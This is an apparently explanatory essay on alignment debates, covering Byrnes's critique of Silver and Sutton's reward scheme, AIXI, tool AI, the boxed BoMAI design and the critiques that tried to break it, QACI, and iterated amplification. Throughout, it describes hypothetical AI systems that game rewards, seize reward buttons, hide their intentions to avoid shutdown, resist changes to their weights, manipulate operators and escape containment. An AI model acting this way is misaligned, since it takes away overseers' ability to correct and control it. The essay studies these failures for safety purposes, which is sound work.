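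One commenter thought that human feedback would easily fix the fitness and Spanish examples. The commenter added that an AI would be too weak to force anyone to give it good feedback while its values were forming, so it would not learn to want to do so. The commenter thought it would more likely learn some complicated stand-in for reward that went wrong in unfamiliar circumstances. Byrnes replied that a chess program learns early in training that losing its queen is bad, but a strong one still discovers when to sacrifice it. He expects powerful agents to keep exploring in the same way.

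Both of them expect a bad outcome, so this exchange gives Silver and Sutton little comfort. But it matters to anyone who wants to repair the scheme, because a better reward function would help against an AI that games the reward but might do nothing about an AI that has learned the wrong lesson from a good reward function.

Byrnes limits his argument to agents that get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement learning. Unlike agents that learn from reward alone, today's language models first learn by imitating human text, and he thinks their apparent kindness is some evidence that they really are kind.

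### The snake pit

Byrnes expected Silver and Sutton to answer that their two-level system was more sophisticated than these examples. Their description was vague, so he guessed at a version and marked the guess with "a big 'if'!". In his version, the user has two buttons labelled "good" and "bad". A small learning system inside the reward function uses the button presses to weight a hundred real-world measurements such as the user's body mass index, a company's profits or Facebook likes. The main agent then trains on the weighted total.

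If s₁ to s₁₀₀ are the measurements and w₁ to w₁₀₀ are the weights, the reward is

w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₀₀s₁₀₀

Each choice of weights is a different reward function, and together the choices form a space that Byrnes calls "a 100-dimensional snake pit". If every reward function in the space leads to a dangerous AI, then a system for choosing among them can only choose a dangerous one, however clever it is. This objection applies to the whole family of reward functions, whether the weights are chosen at random, carefully by a committee, or by any learning system that Silver and Sutton might have had in mind. It would also hold if the guess about the buttons were wrong.

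The logic is valid, so the argument depends on whether *every* reward function in the space is dangerous. Byrnes gives half a dozen examples and has a standing offer to break more. Examples can't cover an infinite space, but they suggest a general argument. The reward depends only on the measurements, and an AI that controlled the measuring instruments could produce any readings that honest work could, along with others that honest work couldn't. Tampering could therefore score at least as well as honest work, and usually better, whatever the weights. The same is true if a neural network replaces the weighted total, as long as its only inputs are the same measurements.

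This argument holds only if the AI can take control of the instruments and is trying to get a high reward. If the AI has no way to reach the examiner, it has to teach Spanish to get that reward.

There are exceptions even for a powerful AI. If every weight is zero, the agent has no reason to do anything, so it is harmless but useless. Byrnes considers a more serious exception, a reward that covers only a short period, such as the user's fitness over the next hour. He agrees that this might remove the motive to disempower people. But it would also remove the ability to make good long-term plans, which Silver and Sutton present as a main attraction of their agents. So "every" should mean every reward function that produces the kind of agent they want.

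The image of a pit also leaves out time. Silver and Sutton's system keeps changing the reward function. Suppose each choice of weights becomes dangerous only after the agent has pursued it for a year. A system that changed the weights every week might then avoid the danger, even though every choice is bad. Byrnes needs a second argument to rule this out, and he gives one earlier in his post.

That argument is about what he calls "the usual agent debugging loop". Developers train an agent and watch what it does. If they don't like the result, they turn it off, change the reward function or the training environment, and try again. He thinks this works well now and will keep working for some time. It fails once an agent plans well enough to treat the developers' interventions as obstacles to plan around, the way someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. Such an agent would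 not let anyone change its weights, and it might hide its intentions until nobody can turn it off.

The snake-pit argument depends on the order of events. One commenter suggested that a reader sympathetic to Silver might call the sketch insufficient but expect researchers to be able to improve it before AIs can do irreversible damage. Byrnes replied that it also matters whether the problem has a workable solution at all. Neither point is about the reward function itself, so writing the function out in full would not settle them.

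Byrnes thinks a good reward function probably exists, because human brains also learn from reward and some humans are kind. He suspects that the relevant human rewards depend on what a person is thinking, not only on what the person does. That would make them different from the reward functions he criticizes, which are based on outward measurements. His argument is compatible with Silver and Sutton's remark that other approaches may be possible.

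In the comments under *Reward function design*, his December 2025 collection of ideas, Byrnes concludes that researchers first need to find a space that contains at least some good reward functions. Trial and error could then help to set the weights, just as people vary in the strength of their drives and do badly at either extreme. He worries even about this second step, because an AI that passes its tests might turn out to care about other AIs and not about humans.

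### When the critic has to give details

Another commenter doubted that developers could build very capable agents without first solving specification gaming. An AI that makes up convincing papers and writes code that doesn't work is of little use, the commenter argued, so companies would have to fix the problem to make progress. Byrnes answered that companies could simply tie the reward to whether the AI was making money. The commenter objected that this proposal was no more detailed than an alignment plan that is easy to describe but hard to implement.

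So Byrnes filled in the details. A person gives the AI a bank account with $100,000 in it and tells it to make money. If the person can later withdraw $1 billion, they wait a year, check for law-breaking and other "funny business", and press a reward button if they find none. Byrnes thinks this would produce profitable agents until one became capable enough to seize the button.

With the details written down, the commenter could point to the part that seemed wrong. The commenter argued that an AI able to make $1 billion could probably also seize the button, and that if it held back for a year, that would be a good sign for alignment. Byrnes said he had meant an AI that could not reach the button yet, perhaps because people had locked it in a bunker. They then traced much of their disagreement to a separate question, whether people can reliably tell good alignment research from bad. The commenter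 thinks checking is much easier than discovering, while Byrnes thinks the field's long-running disputes show how easily wrong arguments convince people. They still disagreed, but their general disagreement about AI had narrowed to one that researchers could study.

Sutton replied to Byrnes on X by 25 April, a day after the post appeared, and Byrnes answered in a thread. By December, Byrnes had not changed his verdict on the proposal. They may disagree partly because they have different aims. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton argued in 2023 that it may be desirable, and even necessary, to grant advanced AI agents autonomy one day. Someone who holds that view has less need for a reward function that keeps agents under their users' control.

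Sutton has also asked in a talk why people already worry about AIs that "don't even exist yet". Byrnes pointed out that Sutton himself reasons about future agents' algorithms in his paper to predict what the agents will be able to do. That reply seems fair, because if a sketch has enough detail to support a forecast of superhuman ability, critics can ask what it implies about the agent's behaviour.

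### What code exposes

Byrnes's guess at the two-level system would look something like this in pseudocode:

```
at every step:
    readings = [heart_rate, hours_of_sleep, tracker_steps, ...]
    reward   = weighted_sum(readings, weights)
    train the agent towards higher reward

whenever someone presses GOOD or BAD:
    weights = adjust(weights, button, readings)
```

Six lines of pseudocode are enough to show several things that are easy to miss in prose. "Steps taken" has become the number on a tracker, because the program needs a number as input, and this makes the paint shaker an obvious problem. The user's satisfaction has become a button press, and the program responds to a press the same way whether the user is happy, frightened or absent.

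The last line calls a function, "adjust", that nobody has written. Silver and Sutton write that feedback can help "to identify and correct any misalignment", and all of that would happen inside "adjust". *Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026), a blog post sympathetic to their programme, points out the same gap by asking which observations should become rewards, which signal should win when two conflict, and how later evidence should revise earlier lessons. A reader of the original prose could easily assume that the design included the answers.

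Code can also show that two descriptions amount to the same thing. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* compares a penalty for lying, which sounds like a good idea, with a penalty for getting caught lying, which sounds like a bad one. But a reward function can only penalise a lie that something has detected, so a programmer who tried to write the first would end up writing the second.

Byrnes asks Silver and Sutton only for the reward function, not a complete AI. The reward function is a tiny part of the program but has a huge influence on what the agent does. His example is a program that gets +1 for winning a board game and −1 for losing. If a programmer swaps the two signs, training produces a program that is expert at losing.

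Byrnes thinks the field neglects this part. He says a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on choosing the reward function and the rest on maximising it. Teaching is starting to give the choice of reward more attention. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes for a Stanford course, opens with King Midas, whose wish turned his food and his daughter to gold, and calls reward hacking a chief concern of AI alignment.

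### When the code is exact and the behaviour is unknown

Silver and Sutton might meet the demand with the single line `reward = network(interactions)`. That would be accurate, but what the network rewards depends on numbers it learns in training, which nobody writes by hand. Byrnes anticipates this and asks for the training data and the loss function, which is the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. This request is sensible, because in the SmartVault round the breaker defeated the baseline scheme by knowing where the labels came from, without knowing how the reporter worked internally.

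The workshop paper *The reward problem* argues that researchers should stop designing reward functions by hand, because the practice holds the field back. If they stop, a critic will have to ask for the procedure that produces the reward function instead of the function itself.

A perfectly clear reward function may still leave the agent's aims uncertain. Many agents choose between plans using a learned value function, which estimates how much reward each plan will bring. The reward function responds only after the agent has acted. Byrnes compares this to people who never try an addictive drug because they judge it a bad plan, even though their brains would reward them for taking it. An AI's value function usually comes to match its reward function as the AI acts and learns from the results, but this correction comes too late if the AI has already edited the reward function or copied itself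 to another computer.

Suppose the whole reward function is "+1 if someone presses the red button on the wall". Byrnes expects an agent trained on this to want the button pressed, and to seize the button if possible. He doesn't think the agent would necessarily break open the wall and short-circuit the wire behind the button, even if it understood how the wire worked. A commenter agreed on the code but thought a slightly smarter agent would short-circuit the wire.

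Byrnes later made this distinction explicit in the comments under *Reward function design*. He writes that designing a reward function "calls for executable code", while people usually describe an AI's intended motivations in ordinary language. When they use mathematics instead, they tend to skip the difficult step of working out which parts of the AI's learned world model correspond to a human or a shutdown switch. Pseudocode with a variable called "human" would skip the same step.

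A later comment under that post does offer a formula, and says that it makes reward hacking impossible. The idea is to pay the AI real money and train it to avoid risk. If w is the AI's wealth, the value it places on that wealth should be

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where a larger α means a stronger dislike of risk. Each extra dollar is worth less to the AI than the one before, so it should prefer a modest, certain payment to a gamble on seizing power. The derivation, which the commenter credits to William MacAskill, sets each payment so that u rises by a fixed multiple, β, of the reward the AI has just earned. Leaving aside the discounting of later rewards and payments, adding up all the steps gives

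u(final wealth) − u(starting wealth) = β × total reward

Behaviour that earns more reward on average therefore also gives the AI more of what the formula says it should value.

Readers can check this because it is a formula. The comment's opening statement leaves out the minus sign before α, so u falls as wealth rises. An AI that followed that version would try to lose money. The derivation further down has the correct sign.

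The proof also covers less than the commenter claims. Suppose the reward comes from passing software tests, and the AI deletes a test that it fails. Its reward and payment both go up, and the equation still holds. The equation defines how to calculate payments, but it doesn't prove that training will produce an AI that values money the way the formula describes. The commenter accepts that some empirical questions need answers before anyone uses the scheme.

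## What changes once a scheme is fully specified?

Byrnes asked Silver and Sutton for a reward function, which is only one part of an AI. Researchers can specify an entire general AI exactly, but so far only by ignoring how long the program would take to run. Unbounded analysis is the study of how such a program would behave with unlimited computing power.

The standard example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the last, whereas a chess player has to choose. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by following every legal sequence of moves to the end of the game. No computer could finish that search, and it took 47 more years and several new ideas before one beat the world champion. But Shannon's program made clear what a chess computer has to do, and where Poe had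 gone wrong.

Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute apply the method to alignment. They reason that someone who can't write the program even for a computer with unlimited power is confused about the problem, and faster hardware won't help. The method is easy to misuse, for example by hiding the hard part in an undefined term. Suppose an agent might damage its own hardware, and its designer adds "the value of all effects on the agent's hardware" to the quantity it maximises. The result looks like a formula, but no computer could evaluate it. The unwritten function "adjust" in Byrnes's guess at the two-level system had the same fault.

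### AIXI

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as a definition of an ideal reinforcement-learning agent. It chooses each action by this formula:

```
a_k = argmax    Σ    ...  max     Σ    (r_k + ... + r_m)  Σ  2^(-length(q))
       a_k   o_k,r_k      a_m  o_m,r_m                    q
```

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a_k | The action at the present step, k |
| o_k, r_k | The observation and the reward that follow that action |
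| m | The last step whose reward counts |
| q | A program that takes in actions and outputs observations and rewards, so a possible description of the world |
| length(q) | The length of that program in bits |
| Σ | Add up over all the possibilities written underneath |
| max, argmax | The highest value that any choice of action gives, and the choice that gives it |

The last sum includes only programs that, when run on a fixed computer U with the actions a_1 to a_m as input, output exactly the observations and rewards in question. These include everything AIXI has already seen, so the sum excludes any program that doesn't reproduce AIXI's past observations and rewards.

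The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each surviving program gets a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so a 10-bit program counts four times as much as a 12-bit one. AIXI uses the weighted programs to predict the rewards of each course of action. It then takes the first action of the best course, assuming it will also choose the best action at every later step.

Nothing in the formula represents the person who gives the rewards or the work they want done. Suppose the programs with most of the weight predict that useful work will earn the maximum reward on nine steps out of ten, while overpowering the user and holding down the reward button will earn it on every step. AIXI then chooses the button. Hutter couldn't reply that he meant r to stand for honest praise, because r is just a number that AIXI adds up.

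In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky complains that most designers, when told how their AI would go wrong, say "Oh, but of course that's not what I meant." He describes Hutter as a rare exception who had specified AIXI so precisely that, after some discussion, he accepted that it would kill its users and seize its reward button. Yudkowsky sees AIXI as the first general AI design that a critic could condemn without getting that reply.

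Even AIXI isn't fully specified, though, because Hutter's formula leaves open the choice of U, which affects which programs count as short. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that some choices lead AIXI into a pointless routine, such as repeating one action forever, because it expects anything else to go too badly to be worth trying. So not every version of AIXI seizes its reward button, but the exceptions are useless to anyone who wants a capable AI.

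### The dispute over tool AI

Yudkowsky's essay was a reply to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In May 2012 Karnofsky had criticised Yudkowsky's organisation, then called the Singularity Institute, for neglecting "tool AI". His example of a tool was Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it but doesn't drive the car.

In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky reduces a tool to two instructions. The program calculates which action would maximise some quantity, given a set of data, and then summarises the calculation in a user-friendly way. Karnofsky thought it was a category error to say that such a program "wants" anything, and he saw no reason to expect its summary to be deceptive. He also thought such a tool might help so much with designing a safe agent that the institute's earlier theoretical work would be redundant.

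He had even written pseudocode, in a conversation with the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn. The program turns the user's request into a utility function, which scores outcomes. It then loops through every possible action, predicts what each would lead to, and reports the action with the best score.

Yudkowsky replied that four parts of this program were "magical", meaning that nobody had said how they would work. These parts had to understand what the user wants, predict outcomes, search for plans and explain the result. Even Google Maps doesn't check every route. It took about 30 years of research to write a program that solves any Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves, although anyone can check a solution. An AI that planned better than people might therefore have to invent and run new algorithms, which Google Maps never does.

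The explanation step is no simpler. If someone asks the chess computer Deep Blue why it moved a pawn, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. The designers might therefore score the AI on whether users end up with accurate beliefs. A reader of Karnofsky's criticism imagined this rule failing when a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The AI tells the patient that they will certainly die soon, and the patient takes their own life in despair. This makes the report accurate and removes the disease at no cost.

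Yudkowsky argued that "just make suggestions" is an English phrase, and that writing a safe program to match it would take much the same expertise as writing a safe agent. He didn't claim that any particular failure was certain, and he allowed that tool AI might turn out to be the best approach.

Karnofsky took up the challenge in the comments. He thought the burden of being precise lay mainly with the institute, but AIXI gave him something exact to work with. He proposed four steps:

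1. Write a program that calculates AIXI's best policy, meaning a rule that gives an action for every possible history. The program prints the policy in readable form and answers questions about its effects. Fixed algorithms do the printing and answering, and nothing in the program can carry out the policy.
2. Study the output and adjust the program until the policy looks safe and desirable.
3. Carry out the policy by some other means.
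4. Repeat until AIXI reliably produces good policies, and only then consider automating more of the process.

He argued that this would be better than working out a theory of safety in advance, because developers could experiment. He asked Yudkowsky where they disagreed.

Yudkowsky said that the main problem was calculating the policy. AIXI's formula scores its sensor data. A programmer can make it pursue any pattern in that data, but not a state of the outside world, such as a patient who has actually recovered. Yudkowsky didn't know how to fix this even in a toy universe like the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Even with unlimited computing power, nobody could specify a program that would learn for itself how such a universe works and still aim to make gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid.

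Yudkowsky thought the printing would be at least as hard. AIXI's plans are raw output signals, and its predictions come from a mixture of programs that might represent the world as atoms, as cells or in some way no person would recognise. A fixed algorithm would therefore have no consistent representation to translate. Answering questions about effects also requires knowing which effects people care about. For example, a plan might free up computer storage by overwriting everyone's music, and an AI that didn't know music was valuable might not mention this. Listing every effect wouldn't help, because the list would never end. Yudkowsky apologised for not being more constructive and admitted that he couldn't describe a tool formally either.

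Karnofsky replied that he had used AIXI because its precision might help identify the dangers, not to present it as a promising path. He agreed that limited sensors and alien internal models sounded like hard problems, but pointed out that ordinary software deals with both. Google Maps has limited data and doesn't think like a person, yet it predicts journeys well and displays its reasoning as a route on a map. Developers achieved this by building and testing interfaces, and he asked why general AI should be different.

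Yudkowsky answered that he had only been explaining why AIXI couldn't represent Karnofsky's suggestion. He drew the general lesson that one should "look a lot harder at an equation" before assuming it does what one wants. He distrusted arguments by analogy to Google Maps, because everyone in these debates has a favourite comparison. His own was the winning entry in Netflix's contest to predict film ratings. It blended 107 algorithms, and its recommendations would be hard to explain. Karnofsky suspected its developers had good ways of understanding it, and asked for examples of existing software where building and testing had failed and proof in advance had been necessary.

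Writing the idea in AIXI's terms showed which part of tool AI was still unspecified, but not whether tool AI is safe. Karnofsky's program is exact about planning and vague about printing, and the printing is what makes it a tool. Yudkowsky's objections are strong against this version. But Karnofsky could abandon it and still claim that some version works, because he had never said this was the one to build. Neither of them could test that broader claim. One reader said AIXI would count as a tool if its only output were a monitor, but another said it would still be choosing what to display in order to serve its goals.

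*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, traces Karnofsky's idea to 2011 and lists problems with AIs that only answer questions. For example, such an AI might manipulate its users into asking easier questions. In 2023 language models still looked more like Karnofsky's tools than many people had expected, because they were useful for many tasks but did little on their own. By late 2026 developers run the leading models as agents, which often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This is good evidence about what people choose to build, but it doesn't show that a pure tool would have been dangerous.

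### A theorem about a sealed room

Hutter later helped design an exact algorithm that was meant to be safe. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), which runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Each episode has a fixed number of steps, and BoMAI tries to maximise only the reward for the current episode. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends and any remaining steps earn no reward.

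BoMAI is meant to remove the incentive that makes AIXI dangerous. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has received all the reward it is designed to maximize, so gaining power outside the room wouldn't increase that reward.

BoMAI learns by comparing world-models, which are programs that predict observations and rewards, as in AIXI. It plans with whichever model is most probable given everything it has seen. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions instead, with probability

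min(1, η × expected information gain)

where η is a positive constant. The more BoMAI expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely the mentor is to take over. Since there is only a finite amount to learn, this probability falls towards zero. The researchers prove that BoMAI's expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's.

They also found a gap in the simple argument for safety. In one world-model, the reward might be the number the operator typed, and in another, the number the computer stores in memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit the data perfectly. But an AI that believed the second model might trick the operator, who would then leave the room and have someone change the stored number. The SmartVault had the same difficulty, since two reporters agreed on all the training data and differed only in the cases that mattered.

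Their solution is to penalise memory. A model that simulates events outside the room during an episode should need more working memory than one that keeps the outside world frozen until the door opens. So a model that uses ℓ cells of memory during an episode starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.01, each extra cell divides the weight by 100.

The safety theorem concerns "benign" models. In a benign model, the rewards for an episode don't depend on anything that BoMAI's actions in that episode cause outside the room. As β gets closer to zero, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1. The theorem depends on these conditions:

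- The true world and the mentor's true way of choosing actions are among the possibilities that BoMAI considers.
- Every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true model. The researchers call this the Space Requirements Assumption.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

In the proof, BoMAI's leading model eventually becomes as accurate as desired. Suppose the true model starts with c times the combined weight of all models that need more memory. Then the chance that these larger models keep returning to the lead is at most 1/c, and a small enough β makes c as large as required. So BoMAI almost certainly ends up with an accurate model that needs no more memory than the true model. By the Space Requirements Assumption, such a model is benign.

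The theorem gives no date by which this will happen. For the time before then, Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument that BoMAI would soon learn that opening the door ends its rewards, long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. They also say that BoMAI has a reason to give convincing answers, which will be correct only as far as the operator can tell the difference. Their evidence for the Space Requirements Assumption is limited too. They found that game-playing programs that scored above the median on a public leaderboard used more memory in larger environments.

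### Attempts to break BoMAI

Michael Cohen had published an earlier version, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, online in 2019 and offered prizes for good comments. That version made four assumptions. Cohen opened a separate thread for objections to each one, and another for objections to the room. He awarded $365 for eight comments.

Critics spent little time working out what Cohen meant. Christiano asked whether he had understood one detail correctly, because it seemed to lead to strange results. Cohen confirmed that he had, and Christiano went on to attack it.

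The detail was how the algorithm penalised world-models. The 2019 version penalised slow models instead of large ones, but it didn't count the time needed to write the model. A model could therefore avoid the penalty by storing precomputed predictions in an enormous lookup table. Christiano calculated that the penalty would do nothing until the number of episodes passed BB(10^12), where BB is the busy beaver function, which grows faster than any computable function. The theorem was still true, but it applied only after more episodes than anyone would ever run. Cohen admitted that he hadn't noticed how bad the problem was before the asymptotic limit, and the objection won $90.

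The largest prize, $120, went to Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety. He pointed out that a very short program can simulate a simple universe in which intelligent aliens evolve. If the aliens realised that someone was using their universe to make predictions, they might predict accurately until BoMAI relied on them, then produce whatever output served their own purposes. One of Cohen's assumptions implied that such a program would lose to one that only made predictions. Dai argued that it might win, because the aliens could discover fast methods of prediction that would take many more bits to write out directly. In a related exchange with Christiano, Cohen put the chance that such models would dominate at perhaps one in five, which is very high for a safety argument, so he conceded the point.

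Christiano noted that the theorem allowed the aliens to cause trouble any finite number of times. Each false prediction would make their model less probable, so they would have to stop eventually, but a single success could be a catastrophe. He also doubted that the theorem needed Cohen's penalty, because even without it, a model that keeps making false predictions will eventually become improbable. Cohen replied that he had wanted a proof that didn't rely on the AI learning from dangerous mistakes. That is a good reason for the penalty, but it also shows that the theorem, as stated, proved less than he wanted.

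Dai objected to the word "benign" because BoMAI could still manipulate the operator's mind to get a higher reward, which might have serious effects outside the room. Cohen replaced the word in the title with "unambitious", which was closer to what he had proved. Dai also gave a counterexample to the claim that BoMAI would keep doing whatever task people wanted. Suppose the operator describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If BoMAI says yes, the operator leaves and the rewards stop, so it says no. Cohen agreed that he had been "a bit sloppy", but the claim is still in the published paper. The counterexample doesn't affect the theorem, which is about world-models, not the quality of the answers.

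When the discussion turned to manipulation, which the theorem doesn't cover, the reply was again to propose a better version of the scheme. Cohen suggested a second person who would watch the operator for signs of hypnosis and could end the episode. Dai answered that fixing one kind of manipulation at a time might eventually turn up a catastrophic kind. Another commenter argued that BoMAI could never solve a problem harder than hacking its operator. Cohen also described a room made of layers of glass, concrete and vacuum, with explosives that would go off if the pressure changed. The same commenter still wouldn't trust the room to contain a superintelligent AI, because information might escape in ways nobody knows about.

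For the 2020 paper, Cohen replaced the speed penalty with the memory penalty, which made two of the old assumptions obsolete. Readers can see exactly what this repair changed. A critic of the new version has to describe a world-model that is accurate, isn't benign and needs no more memory than the true one. One starting point is the idea, which won David Krueger a $20 prize in 2019, that a model might reuse its simulation of human thoughts to simulate future events. An accurate model already has to represent the operator's thoughts, and some of those are about the world outside.

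### An exact goal for an unspecified AI

A proposal can also specify one part exactly and leave another open. Tamsin Leake's QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval), which she set out formally in 2023, is a mathematical definition of a goal. A researcher saves a question in a file, thinks for some time, and saves an answer in a second file. The definition locates both files within a formal description of the world, then specifies what the second would have contained if the first had held a different question. Substituting questions such as what an AI should do turns the researcher's hypothetical answers into a goal.

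Nobody could calculate those answers exactly, so the plan also needs an AI that can pursue a mathematical goal while still uncertain about what it implies. QACI doesn't specify that AI, and a precise goal doesn't help if the AI fails to pursue it. A critic can test the goal much as Cohen's critics tested BoMAI, for instance by asking whether the definition might pick out the wrong file. But a critic who says the AI would learn to pursue something else is again attacking a family of versions, and Leake can fairly ask which training method the critic means.

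### How much ideal programs show about real ones

AIXI and BoMAI can't run on any real computer, so one could object that arguments about them have little to do with systems people actually build. Cohen and colleagues, who call BoMAI "wildly intractable", reply that "future AI" is too vague to prove anything about, so researchers need an exact algorithm to stand in for it. They add that nobody could have thought of AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go, without first knowing minimax, the basic method of searching through moves and countermoves.

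That reply explains why exact models are worth studying, but not how far their results carry over. In the 2019 discussion, Christiano argued that if BoMAI becomes safe only when it is also hopelessly uncompetitive, its behaviour in the limit is a poor guide to its earlier behaviour. Cohen accepted this in principle but didn't think BoMAI's safety depended on its being uncompetitive. He also acknowledged that researchers would have to check whether each practical shortcut broke the safety argument.

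Flaws found in an ideal program seem to carry over to practical programs better than safety guarantees do. AIXI seizes the button because doing so yields more reward, and any reward-maximising agent capable of seizing it could get the same reward. A weaker program may not find the opportunity. In 2011 researchers published an approximation of AIXI that learned to play a simple form of Pac-Man and posed no danger. The argument also doesn't apply directly to a trained network that has learned to pursue something other than its reward. BoMAI's safety, by contrast, depends on exactly how it weighs every possible world-model, which is the first thing a practical version would have to give up.

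## Can a scheme be defended one part at a time?

Michael Cohen defended a single written algorithm, so everyone could see what his repair changed. A proposer with a looser scheme can adjust whichever part is under attack without checking that the adjusted parts still fit together. Yudkowsky made this complaint in 2018 about iterated amplification, which was then Christiano's main approach to alignment.

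### How iterated amplification works

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed iterated amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) for tasks that people can neither do well nor judge unaided. One of their examples is choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. A person's snap judgement may be poor, and the long-term results would take ten years to observe. But the person could split the question into smaller ones, such as what each design would cost and which passengers it would serve badly, have copies of an AI assistant answer them, and combine the answers.

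Training repeats two steps:

1. **Amplification.** A person answers questions with the help of several copies of the current assistant.
2. **Distillation.** A new assistant learns to give the group's answers on its own.

At first the assistant answers at random, so the person does all the work and the assistant learns to copy the simplest answers. The person can then use those answers to handle slightly harder questions, and the assistant learns those too. If each question splits into five, ten rounds produce a tree with nearly ten million questions at the bottom. The final assistant should therefore behave roughly like a very large team of copies of the person.

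Programs that teach themselves Go improve in a similar way, but the rules of Go determine who won. Amplification has no outside score, and its only standard is how the person divides questions and combines answers.

Christiano and colleagues list three design decisions: which tasks to train on, how the group works together, and how the assistant learns from the group. Each has many free variables.

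### Yudkowsky's complaint

Yudkowsky wrote *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* before that paper appeared, working from Christiano's earlier posts and their conversations. He reported that Christiano's replies to his objections answered each one but seemed to make other difficulties worse. He could not find a "consistent simultaneous setting of the variables" in which the whole scheme worked. He also warned that he might be attacking a straw version of his own making.

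The open choices that matter most are how long each simulated person runs, how exactly the AI imitates people, and how capable the starting agent is.

Yudkowsky imagined simulated people who each run for one day, knowing only arithmetic at the start and able to understand algebra by the evening. He asked how a long series of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, which Martens applied to training neural networks in *Deep learning via Hessian-free optimization*. Yudkowsky chose this technique because no everyday metaphor explains it well enough to use in a design. Each person could follow instructions and pass on notes, but none would understand the result.

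Yudkowsky compares such a group to John Searle's Chinese room. In that thought experiment, a person who speaks no Chinese follows rules for arranging symbols, and the room as a whole answers in Chinese. The person can't use the room to order the food they like. Similarly, good people who don't understand what their group is designing can't ensure that the design is good.

Longer runs would help, and Yudkowsky thought a civilization of long-lived Christianos could do nice things. But each training example would then record a person's work over the whole longer run. In a year, a thousand people could produce 365,000 day-long examples, about 12,000 month-long ones, or 1,000 year-long ones. As Yudkowsky understood it, Christiano limited runs to a day because month-long runs would yield too few examples.

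Exact imitation appealed to Yudkowsky because it avoids what he calls the "X-and-only-X" problem. It is easy to check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but hard to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send phone signals. An exact copy of a trustworthy person would do nothing that the person wouldn't do. But copying someone exactly takes more ability than outdoing them. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator, yet needs pencil and paper to imitate one. Yudkowsky concluded that only a superintelligence could copy people exactly, and that somebody would have to make it safe first.

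When imitation is inexact, the protection depends on the kind of error. Yudkowsky thinks most of the protection would remain if the copy were certain to be Christiano with five fewer IQ points. But a copy that is only good enough to pass for human in a test could have any harmful property that people can't detect.

A weaker starting agent should be easier to imitate, but it also understands less. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who each lived for a day would ever invent the wheel, but he expected that imitating them faithfully would take a very powerful AI.

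### Eight combinations

Yudkowsky's objections fit into a table, though he didn't draw one up himself. In the table, "long" means months or years, an "able" agent is someone like Christiano, and a "weak" agent has an IQ of about 90.

| Each agent runs for | Imitation | Starting agent | What rules it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A day | Exact | Able | Too little understanding; cost of exact imitation |
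| A day | Exact | Weak | Even less understanding; cost of exact imitation |
| A day | Inexact | Able | Too little understanding; lost guarantee |
| A day | Inexact | Weak | Even less understanding; lost guarantee |
| Long | Exact | Able | Too few examples; cost of exact imitation |
| Long | Exact | Weak | Too few examples; cost of exact imitation |
| Long | Inexact | Able | Too few examples; lost guarantee |
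| Long | Inexact | Weak | Too few examples; lost guarantee |

Each objection applies to only four of the eight rows, so a proposer can always answer it by pointing to one of the other four. But every row is open to two objections. A proposer might say at different times that the agents could run for longer, that a day is enough, that the copies could be exact, and that they needn't be. Each answer is reasonable, but no version of the scheme fits all four.

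The choice of starting agent never decides a row. It only makes some objections more or less serious.

The table simplifies the choice, because running time isn't limited to two values. One commenter thought agents who ran for a week could absorb what others had learned and add to it, but agents who ran for half an hour could not. The thousand people could produce about 52,000 week-long examples in a year. If that were enough to train on, a one-week running time might avoid both objections.

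An earlier exchange shows how repairing one part can damage another. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could trust the powerful AI that does the imitating. As he remembered the answer, developers would train a million different predictors, so that at least one would be honest, and check them against real people whenever the predictors disagreed.

Yudkowsky estimated how much work this would take. Suppose a dishonest predictor makes room for its fake messages by taking a millionth of the probability away from the genuine ones. Each check against a real person then multiplies its odds, relative to an honest predictor, by 0.999999. A million checks divide the odds by about 2.7, and seven million divide them by about 1,100. Some of the million predictors could improve their odds by gambling, so he doubled the figure to 14 million checks. At one day of thought per check, that is about 38,000 years of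 human thought. Developers would also have to run a million AIs instead of one.

Christiano agreed that a millionfold slowdown would be fatal, and thought a tenfold one almost certainly would be too. But he had mentioned the million predictors only as one of three techniques that might work, and had since become pessimistic about it. He also guessed that a few checks per dishonest predictor would be enough. Yudkowsky had acknowledged that the million predictors might be just an illustration, but said he hadn't seen a more efficient scheme.

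### The same choices on Christiano's premises

Christiano accepts that exact imitation is implausible and says his approach doesn't rely on it. Alex Zhu, in *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), calls it a common misconception that the scheme is only repeated imitation. Each new assistant starts out by imitation, but most of the safety is supposed to come from training it to satisfy an overseer who also questions it about its reasoning. Christiano asked for corrections to serious errors in earlier drafts of the FAQ, then endorsed it as a reasonable account of his views.

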